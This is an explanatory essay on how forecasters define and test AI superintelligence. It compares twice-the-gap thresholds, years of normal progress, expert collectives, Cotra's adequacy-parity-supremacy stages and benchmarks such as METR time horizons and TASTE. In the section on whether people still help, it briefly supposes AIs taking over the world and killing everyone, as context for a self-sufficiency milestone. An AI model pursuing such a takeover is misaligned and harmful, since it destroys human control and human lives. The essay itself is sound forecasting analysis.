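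Greenblatt expects about six tenfold increases in effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, which adds 7.2 SD to the AI's ability. He imagines a field of 2 million people, with a company's median employee 1.5 SD above the field's median and its few best researchers at 4.5 SD. An AI that starts level with those few would end the year at 11.7 SD. A SIAR must exceed them by twice the 3 SD gap between them and the company's median employee, which puts the threshold at 10.5 SD, so the AI would qualify. But April's standard for ASI, applied to AI research, measures the gap across the whole field. The best of 2 million people is about 5 SD above the field's median, so the threshold is 15 SD and the AI would still be about 3 SD short.

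Redwood Research's post also counts progress directly in gaps, without using SDs. Suppose the first year brings five ordinary years' worth of progress, and AI had needed two ordinary years to go from the level of the company's median researcher to that of its best few. It would then gain 2.5 gaps in the year, more than the two a SIAR needs. But AI would already have been speeding up research during the crossing. If the crossing took one calendar year but contained three ordinary years' worth of progress, another five ordinary years' worth would bring only 1.7 gaps, and the AI would miss the threshold. Forecasters could use this method only after AI had crossed the company's range, and they would need to know how much AI had sped up research during the crossing.

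Greenblatt also considers measuring progress by rank, with each tenfold increase in effective compute making the AI's rank 20 times better. Going from one in a thousand to the SIAR's one in 10²⁰ would then take about 13 tenfold increases, compared with 5 if each adds 1.2 SD. Under this model, even his very fast first year would leave the AI less than halfway to the December threshold. He suspects that rank fits better near the top of the human range but predicts progress that is too slow above it. He thinks today's best possible Go program would easily beat the best human from a billion Earths, while the rank model would predict a weaker program.

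### The updates of 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and reported that Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Because both milestones moved by similar amounts, the April 2026 update makes takeoff start earlier but doesn't much shorten the time between the AC and TED-AI. Lifland's dates on AXRP match the older forecast, although the interview came out in August.

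The update keeps the December model's wording for the definition of a TED-AI, and its changes concern evidence about coding. METR had published a new version of its time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo now expected the horizon to double every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months, down from 5.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an AC needs, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had expected an AC to need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut that to one year. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the AC forward by about six months. By comparison, adding two more gaps to the definition of a SIAR would delay the SIAR by less than three months in the April 2025 calculation with *R* at 3.25. The written definition of the AC didn't require either horizon,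 so he could move the date without rewording it.

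## Other yardsticks for superintelligence

The twice-the-gap definitions place superintelligence above the best people, so no person's performance can be measured at that level. Other writers avoid this by comparing AI with its own past progress, with whole organisations or with the best person in each field, or by asking whether people still add anything to the AI's work. Ajeya Cotra of METR warns in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

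### Years of normal progress

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, measure takeoff in years of normal AI progress. They imagine a company that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips afterwards. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would then bring more than three years of normal AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

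A normal year of progress is a tenfold increase in effective compute, roughly the recent annual rate. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If only software improves, one normal year of progress therefore requires two years' worth of the usual software improvement. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years, and getting from ChatGPT to o3 took three more.

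A company can measure its effective compute without knowing how much researchers differ from one another, but how much effective compute grows in a normal year is uncertain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also estimates growth of about tenfold a year, by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for better algorithms. But it cites another estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would raise growth to more than 22-fold a year. A millionfold increase would then equal 4.4 normal years of growth instead of six.

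The unit's main weakness is that it has no endpoint. "Six years of progress in one year" could describe an AI slightly better than people or one vastly better. Davidson and Houlden use footnotes to translate their unit into gaps between researchers. They assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so going from the median to the best improves rank a thousandfold. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two more thousandfold steps above the best human, which puts it at about the level of the best researcher from a million Earths.

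The AIs at the start of their simulation are only as good as the average employee, perhaps a hundredfold below the best in rank. To become SIARs, they must improve their rank 100-million-fold. Davidson and Houlden use Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that this requires a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress at the normal pace. On that estimate, the April 2025 forecast fits six years of progress into eight months. If artificial superintelligence (ASI) is another four years of normal progress away, which Davidson and Houlden only suppose, the forecast fits ten years into thirteen months. Their own model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than that.

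This translation depends heavily on the starting point. In their main text, Davidson and Houlden start from AIs as good as the top experts, and six years of progress takes them nearly three gaps above those experts. In the footnote about the SIAR, they start from average employees, and six years takes the AIs only two gaps above the best. They call the difference a minor caveat, but by their own conversion, a hundredfold difference in rank equals a year and a half of progress, a quarter of the six years.

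Measuring gaps in orders of magnitude of rank also makes the SIAR much easier to reach than in the December 2025 model. Two steps of 1,000 times each above a one-in-a-thousand researcher give a one-in-a-billion researcher, whereas the December threshold is about one in 10²⁰. Both thresholds are "twice the gap", but at Greenblatt's rate, an AI level with the best human is 4.5 normal years from the first and about 13 from the second.

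Davidson and Houlden also estimate how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They treat every value between six and sixteen normal years as equally likely. A SIAR is at the bottom of that range. If ASI is ten normal years away, in 40% of their cases no amount of software research could produce it without more hardware.

Their estimate of *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research, also depends on assumptions about human ability. Their best data come from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, so *r* was 1.4. They multiply this by 2 because efficient training also allows cleverer AIs, which are more useful than extra copies. Experiments with small models suggest multiplying by 1.7 instead, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Other adjustments then bring *r* down to 1.2. Had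 they used 1.7, *r* would be about 1.0, and progress would neither speed up nor slow down. With 2.5, it would be 1.5. Whether software progress accelerates therefore depends partly on how much more a cleverer researcher gets done, which is close to what Kokotajlo and Lifland asked their eight respondents.

The AI Futures Project prefers to model research taste because it expects better taste to drive most of any software explosion. But researchers have tracked efficiency for years, while estimates of taste are based on a few small surveys and a lot of guesswork.

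### Tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, use "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as the median person. They use "ASI" for a system that exceeds "the performance of large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They chose this high threshold to avoid deciding whether millions of copies of an AI are one system or many.

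One definition, more concrete than most, requires the AI to reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The group may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without that limit, the standard would rise whenever people got better tools, and a good enough group could in principle meet any standard by building an ASI and using it to solve the problem.

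This definition doesn't need a scale that extends beyond the best human, because the forecaster can add up the work of people who exist. But the forecaster does need to know how much output grows with group size. If output is proportional to the number of people, 20,000 experts achieve 20,000 times as much as one. If it rises with the square root of that number, they achieve about 141 times as much. Some tasks hardly benefit from more people. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by comparing the AI with whatever does best, which may be a single person. On those tasks, an AI only has to beat the best individual, by any margin.

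The 2010 limit also apparently applies to the people but not to the AI. An AI that had read every paper published since then could win on a problem solved in 2018 by looking up the answer. Its advantage would grow every year, so an AI in 2040 could pass with less intelligence than one in 2027 would need. The limit can also favor the group at some tasks, such as chess, where they could use a program from 2010 that already played better than any person.

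OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2023, suggesting that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of that year's largest corporations. This standard is easier to meet than matching a perfectly coordinated group, because meetings and office politics slow real corporations down. It is also easier to picture, because corporations report what they produce.

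However, measuring that output in money would be a mistake. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 of computing in six years. If competition pushed prices down as fast, an AI could do all the work of today's largest corporation and earn less than a small shop. Forecasters would have to count the work itself or value it at the prices people paid before AI could do it.

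### A scale without people

Genewein and colleagues justify their rather loose thresholds by appealing to a measure that doesn't involve people. The Legg–Hutter score is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. In symbols,

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × performance,

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. An agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out the calculations. Real systems can only approach it from below.

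Intelligence is a continuum on this scale, so Genewein and colleagues see no need to fix the exact points where AGI and ASI begin. They only need the two to be far apart, which the scale's weights make doubtful. A task that takes 100 more bits to describe gets 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight, and describing the work of a surgeon or a tax lawyer would take a very long program. An AI could therefore go from median to vastly superhuman at every human job while its score barely changed.

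They say they don't use the score literally, and mention that one could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. That would probably fix the problem with the weights. But somebody would then have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one matters, and it still wouldn't be clear which score counts as superintelligent.

### Better than everyone

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, from which Genewein and colleagues take their notion of AGI, ranks AI systems against people. At the top level, a system outperforms 100% of people. To test for this, someone only has to find out whether any person can still beat the AI, without defining a unit of ability or assuming how ability is distributed.

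However, the scale stops there. As in the invented lab of ten, an AI that makes 17 findings a year and one that makes 17,000 get the same rank, and this framework does not add imaginary people to the comparison to separate them.

If a forecast ends takeoff when AI outperforms 100% of people, a takeoff that starts when AI matches the top experts is over almost immediately. One that starts at the median lasts only as long as AI takes to cross the human range. At Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 standard deviations (SD) per tenfold increase in effective compute, going from the median researcher to the best of a thousand takes about 2.6 tenfold increases. Reaching the December SIAR takes another 5.2, so a rank-based forecast would cover only a third of the tenfold increases between the median researcher and the SIAR.

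Ranks work much better within the human range. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. One professional in ten is still above that level, so a comparison with real people can distinguish an AI at the 85th percentile from one at the 95th. Greenblatt estimates that AI reaches the 90th percentile about one tenfold increase after the median, with more than half of the way from the median to the best still to go.

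In a question about takeoff, the forecasting site Metaculus counts an AI as superintelligent if it can do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each domain. The AI is allowed up to seven days to acquire an ability it lacks. The tasks include physical sports, preparing and serving food, and psychotherapy, but the AI can design robots or other systems to do them.

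In July 2025, 320 forecasters on Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) gave a median of 29.9 months. The middle half of the forecast ran from about 8 months to 10 years, with a 12% chance of more than 50 years. By October the estimate had risen to 32.6 months. A separate question about a "superintelligent oracle", which would only have to answer questions, had a median of 22.4 months.

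The standard is lower than the AI Futures Project's ASI in that an AI only has to match the best human, which makes it closer to Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). But it is higher in that it includes physical skills such as playing football, which neither ASI nor TED-AI requires. Someone who expects AI to outthink everyone within months but robots to stay clumsy for a decade could therefore give the same answer as someone who expects slow progress at everything, and readers can't tell from the median which view produced it.

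### Whether people still help

Cotra compares what an industry produces with and without its people. In her newsletter she calls the stages adequacy, parity and supremacy. Suppose people and AI together produce *T*, people alone produce *P* and AI alone produces *A*. The conditions are then

- adequacy: *A* > 0
- parity: *A* > *P*
- supremacy: *A* > *T*.

Farm machinery hasn't reached even adequacy, because the machines would sit idle if nobody could do any farm work, though Cotra expects that yields would fall by well over 90% without them. At parity, an industry would lose more by giving up its AI than by giving up its people, though it might still lose a lot without the people. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached this stage, because a person working with a chess engine can only slow it down.

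Parity uses the same comparison as the December model's automated coder (AC), which must be as productive alone as human coders without AI. Cotra's own "full automation" of AI research is stricter. It requires that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace of technical progress. Suppose people and AI together would make 100 useful findings a year, people alone would make 10, and AI alone would make 60. The company would be past parity but short of full automation, because firing the staff would cut its pace by 40%.

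This measure doesn't require knowing how human ability is distributed, or even who the best human is. It also accounts for everything that affects the work, including speed and cost. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person loses the equivalent of 30 hours of human thinking whenever it waits an hour for a reply. It could therefore work better without people even if it were no smarter than they are.

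For the same reason, supremacy is weak evidence of superintelligence. Automatic lifts gain nothing from an operator, but they are not superintelligent. Superintelligence doesn't guarantee supremacy either. An AI might design far better experiments than any human and still produce nothing if there was nobody to load the samples. Cotra partly addresses this by treating AI research and AI production separately. Production includes everything from mines to chip factories, and she thinks supremacy there would bring supremacy at practically any physical contest with a clear outcome.

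She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and wouldn't be very surprised if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that. She expects the last step to be quick because at parity the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The speed-up would come largely from the number of researchers, which the twice-the-gap condition leaves out.

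Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a similar definition, "human obsolescence", under which an AI would count as ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They think this sets a higher bar than beating organisations, perhaps much higher if people with AI tools can keep adding something. They also worry that readers would misunderstand it. Even if people could add nothing to an AI's thinking, its work would be useful only if somebody wanted the results.

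In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a further milestone for people who worry about AI taking over the world. It requires a population of AIs, with chips, power stations and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. As she explains in Planned Obsolescence, this depends on deployment as well as ability. AIs that could run a power station still wouldn't be self-sufficient if people had kept that job. She thinks AIs will more likely than not reach the milestone within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about this, and Lee thinks it might never happen.

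A self-sufficiency test avoids arguments about what "virtually all cognitive tasks" means. The threshold also matters because AIs that killed everyone in a takeover before reaching it would not survive either. But the test requires a broad range of skills rather than high intelligence. Bacteria have survived without people for billions of years. A population of AIs with the skills of competent engineers, miners and electricians might also survive, while a far more intelligent AI without robots would soon run out of power.

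### A million copies of the best human

An AI could be exactly as good as the best human in every field but run as a million copies, each 30 times as fast as a person. Bostrom would call this speed or collective superintelligence, rather than quality superintelligence. The table compares it with the opposite case, an AI that is two gaps above the best human in every field but works at human speed and needs so much computing power that no one can run a second copy.

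| Definition | A million fast copies, equal to the best human | One slow copy, two gaps above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| SIAR (April 2025) | No, not skilled enough | No, too slow and too few |
| ASI (December 2025) | No, but probably a TED-AI | Skilled enough, but needs too much compute |
| Genewein and colleagues | Probably | Probably not |
| OpenAI (2023) | Yes | No, too little output |
| Levels of AGI | No, only ties with the best | Yes |
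| Metaculus | Yes, if it can design the robots | Only if it can design them within a week |
| Cotra's supremacy at research | Probably | No, people would still add a lot |

Genewein and colleagues have the million copies doing 30 million years' worth of work in one year, and the group of 20,000 experts doing 200,000 years' worth in ten. The copies put in 150 times as much labour in a tenth of the time, and would very likely outperform the experts on any work that people can divide up. They might still fail on problems that depend on one person having a very good idea, since no copy is more likely to have it than the best human. A million attempts would help if the copies thought differently from one another, but they may all miss the same thing. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matches but does not exceed human experts across many tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence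 between their AGI and their ASI.

The result under "Levels of AGI" could easily change. If each copy were 0.1% better than the best human, even a single copy on an ordinary computer would pass. Counting speed as part of performance would also let the copies pass. Neither change would matter much under the AI Futures Project's definition, because the copies would still be almost two gaps short.

Davidson and Houlden set no threshold for superintelligence, but their scale still allows a comparison with a million copies. Their example starts with 30,000 top-expert AIs that think 30 times as fast as people. A million is 33 times as many, or about five doublings. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies. Five doublings therefore equal fifteen months of software progress, or between seven and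 eight months of normal AI progress. They estimate that going from the top experts to a SIAR takes about four and a half years of normal AI progress. By this measure, the gap between the copies and a SIAR is mostly one of quality, and multiplying the number of copies again would close it slowly.

People who worry about jobs or military power may find it perverse not to call the million copies superintelligent, since they could do nearly all the cognitive work in a country and human experts would have almost nothing to add. How much this disagreement affects a takeoff forecast depends on how soon such a system improves itself. If it appeared at about the same time as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), counting it as superintelligent would make the forecast date three and a half months earlier in the April simulation, and about two and a half years earlier in the December model with the median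 value of *r* and no new chips.

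## Testing whether an AI has passed the threshold

To show that an AI is above the best person by twice the gap between the median person and the best person, a tester has to place all three on the same scale. The threshold is three times the best person's position minus twice the median person's, so an error in the best person's position moves the threshold three times as far. The tester has to measure these positions, which a forecaster can assume, using tasks that both people and the AI can attempt.

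### Tests with a maximum score

Most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, and an AI's score is the share it gets right. Since no score can exceed 100%, an AI can far outscore the best human only if that human does badly. The table assumes that ability rises with the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, as many statistical models of exams do.

| Median expert | Best expert | AI one gap above the best | AI two gaps above the best |
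|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 38% | 77% |
| 10% | 35% | 72% | 93% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 98.5% |
| 70% | 90% | 97% | 99.3% |

In the last two rows, every AI that is clearly better than the best expert scores close to 100%. In the third row, an AI one gap above the best expert would miss two or three questions on a 43-question test, and an AI two gaps above would miss at most one, so a little luck could reverse their order.

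FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, has 43 questions in its corrected version. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A perfect score on 43 problems is compatible with any underlying success rate above about 93%, and even a much better mathematician than Astra couldn't score higher than that perfect score.

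The human side of the comparison is also unclear. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores on AI benchmarks, lists 35% for people on FrontierMath as a whole. About 40 exceptional undergraduates and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, and the 35% counts every problem that any team solved. If the best mathematician alone would get 35% and the median one 10%, an AI would need 93% to be two such gaps ahead of the best. Astra's score on the hardest tier would then make it superintelligent at this kind of mathematics. But specialists would solve far more problems in a month than in an afternoon, and someone must have known the answer to each problem to mark it. If "the best human" means the best specialist for each problem with unlimited time, people score close to 100% and no AI can have a measurable lead.

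Harder tests help only until AIs catch up, which can happen quickly. In a late 2025 survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a very hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

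### Task length

METR's time horizon seems to avoid the problem of a maximum score, because tasks can always be longer. METR rates each task by how long people take to complete it. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the AI can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper bound. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A few months later, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Other task sets have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model on tasks it has to answer without writing out its reasoning first.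 Astra came close to completing the whole set, so its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Longer tasks let the test measure longer time horizons, but testers can't easily pay many people to spend months on each one. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, the time assigned to a task is the average over successful human attempts, or a rough estimate if nobody succeeded. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the AIs' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes how long horizons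 take to double, so the trend is more reliable than the estimate for any one AI.

Changing the tasks can also change the measured gaps between AIs. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The ratios of GPT-5's estimate to the older models' estimates therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6, although the models had not changed.

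A time horizon could in principle express the twice-the-gap condition. Suppose everyone gets one week per project. The median researcher completes about half of the projects that typically take a median researcher a week. If the best researcher gets 3.25 times as much done, she completes half of those that would take the median researcher 3.25 weeks. An AI at the threshold would then complete half of those that would take the median researcher 34 weeks. But an AI with the median researcher's skill, working 30 times as fast, would reach 30 weeks. This test would hardly distinguish a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) from a very fast ordinary one, although the gap is supposed to measure skill alone.

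Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are barely harder for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody can check how human time converts into difficulty for tasks longer than any that people have completed.

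It is also unclear what a horizon means for a task no human can finish. If a project takes 200 years of work but can be divided up, a team could do it, and the horizon would measure the AI against the team's labour. If no person or team could do the task, the human time is infinite. One success at such a task would show that the AI can do something people can't, but not how far ahead of them it is.

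An unsolved problem gives only a lower bound on the time people would need to solve it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), Rodriguez mentions that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had defeated people for 87 years. That doesn't give any AI a horizon of 87 years, because the horizon requires a 50% success rate, and an AI that tried a thousand old problems and solved one would have a rate of 0.1%. The 87 years are also a poor measure of how many hours mathematicians spent on the problem.

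AI agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. That would put the 50% horizon on this work at a few hours at most, compared with the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data like these to argue that benchmarks, which need clear success or failure, leave out much of what makes real work hard. Success also varied widely by type of work, with OpenAI's agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

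### One scale for many tests

A test that is too easy for one AI may still separate weaker ones, so researchers can join many tests into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

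1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer program fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has almost the same difficulty but a shallower slope.

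The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice doesn't affect the twice-the-gap condition, because adding a constant to every position, or multiplying every position by a constant, leaves the ratio between two gaps unchanged. The shape of the curve matters more, because a different curve could stretch the top of the scale relative to the middle, and an AI that was two gaps ahead might then be only one and a half gaps ahead. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point by comparing the ECI with IQ.

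Epoch AI notes that the ECI has no maximum, but the tests behind it have maximum scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be placed on the index. If an AI scored 99% on every test, Epoch AI couldn't place it until someone wrote harder ones.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has placed groups of people on this kind of scale by treating each group as another AI model. It used the original units of Ho and colleagues' method rather than ECI points, and GPT-5 scores 2.81 in its new fit.

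| Group | Position | Compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top performer | 4.53 | 1.72 above |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 0.16 above |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 0.27 below |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 1.27 below |
| Average human | 0.55 | 2.26 below |

If the domain expert stands in for the median professional and the top performer for the best, the gap is 1.99 and the threshold is 4.53 + 3.98 = 8.51. The Lab projects that AI will match the top performer around October 2027 if progress stays linear. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so this implies progress of about 0.8 a year. At that rate AI would cross the remaining two gaps around the end of 2032, but takeoff forecasts don't assume steady progress.

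The human positions are too uncertain for the result to mean much. Most groups have only two to four scores. On the technical tests, the "top performer" combines the scores of two people: the top player on GeoBench, a test that uses images, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on a set of competition problems. Both scored 90%, close to the flat part of the curve. If they had scored 95%, and both tests had a slope of 1, the top performer would be about 0.75 higher and the threshold more than 2.2 higher, which is nearly three years of progress at the Lab's rate.

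The Lab also had to drop 8 of the 38 benchmarks because some tasks are easy for people but hard for AI. With all 38 included, ordinary people scored higher than domain experts, so the gap between the two groups would be negative. The researchers had mostly tested experts on hard science and ordinary people on common-sense questions, which count as difficult under this method because AIs used to fail them.

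To express the gap in ECI points properly, someone would have to give the same tests to a whole reference group, including its median and best members. Some tests would have to be hard enough that the best person fails about half the questions, and others would have to be much harder, so that the AI also fails some questions. The AIs' results could then link the two kinds of test. For a SIAR, the questions would also have to measure skill at AI research. The index's current benchmarks mostly have short answers that a computer can check, and an AI could do extremely well on them without being good at choosing experiments.

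### Research taste

The TASTE benchmark tests research judgment more directly. Baig and colleagues started with 93 research proposals written by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have led to them. The model then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 such questions. Four safety researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

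An AI gets a pair right by picking the proposal that this researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, but only 48% when it did less reasoning. Every other model scored close enough to 50% that it might have been guessing. Some errors came from giving too much weight to whether a proposal answered its question, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. On 18 pairs written for the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

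TASTE can show that an AI's judgment is worse than an expert's, but it can't measure judgment much better than an expert's, because an expert's opinion is the answer key. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better and experts make independent mistakes. If two experts agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. An AI with perfect judgment would also score about 87%, because it would disagree with the answer key wherever the key was wrong, and an AI could score 100% only by repeating the experts' mistakes.

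On the same assumptions, an AI that was right 95% of the time would score 83%, and one that was right 99% of the time would score 86%. The second AI makes a fifth as many mistakes, but a tester would need more than a thousand pairs to detect the difference reliably. The problem is worse when experts share a mistaken belief, because an AI that recognized the mistake would lose marks for answering correctly.

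An AI can also get better at predicting experts' judgments without getting better at science. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 6,749 scientists of ideas that AIs had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. A fairly small model trained on the ratings correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two ideas a biologist would find more novel, while peer reviewers in a separate set of conference submissions agreed with one another 61% of the time. The model learned scientists' preferences, including their biases, but its training data didn't include which ideas would turn out to be right.

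METR's November update has the same limit. METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This is decent evidence that the AIs were worse than METR's researchers at the task. But if an AI one day designs evaluations whose value the staff can't see, the staff will judge those useless too.

If an AI's predictions are graded against experimental results instead of expert opinion, it can get credit for being right when every expert was wrong. Baig and colleagues mention two earlier studies that use experimental results, one of which tests whether language models can predict the outcomes of AI research. But a test that only involves predicting which of two methods will work better still has a maximum score, and chance may partly determine which method wins.

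A test based on experiment budgets would fit the definition better. In the April forecast, a SIAR is an AI that needs about a tenth as many experiments as the best researcher to make the same progress. A lab could give its best researcher 100 experiments on a problem and count how many the median researcher needs to make the same progress. If the answer is 325, the ratio *R* is 3.25, and an AI at the threshold has to match the best researcher with 100 / 3.25², or about 9, experiments. Luck would matter a lot with only 9 experiments, so the lab would have to repeat the comparison on many problems. The AI and both researchers would have to start with the same knowledge, and the researchers would have to work without AI help, which may become harder as they lose practice.

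This is probably the closest thing to a direct test of the April definition, because it measures the AI's lead and the gap between people in the same unit. The lead it can measure is limited, since no AI can use fewer than one experiment, but the lab can raise that limit by starting with more than 100. The main obstacle is the computing power the test requires. A company racing to build better AI might not want to let a median researcher use that power on 325 experiments that an AI could have chosen better.

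### Faster research

An AI vastly better than people at AI research should speed up AI progress, and outsiders might be able to see the speed-up. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and says that growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

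Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models make the acceleration clear. METR got its factor of two by comparing the slopes of a benchmark index before and after October 2025, and a scale with slightly different spacing would give a different factor.

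Asking staff is easier but less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This at least estimates the value of labour, which is what the April definition measures, though researchers may not know what losing 40% of their colleagues would be like.

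Even a perfectly measured speed-up is only indirect evidence of ability. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in the April forecast is no more skilled than the best human, but it makes software progress 25 times faster, mostly because it works faster and runs as many copies. A new technique can also speed up progress without any AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and credited it to reasoning models, which spend more time on a problem before answering.

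Slow progress rules out a SIAR more reliably than fast progress confirms one. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a SIAR to make progress 250 times faster. If they are even roughly right, a twofold speedup makes it very unlikely that Anthropic was using one in October 2026. A 250-fold speedup would be much harder to interpret, because many fast copies of an excellent but not superintelligent researcher might also achieve it with enough computing power for their experiments.

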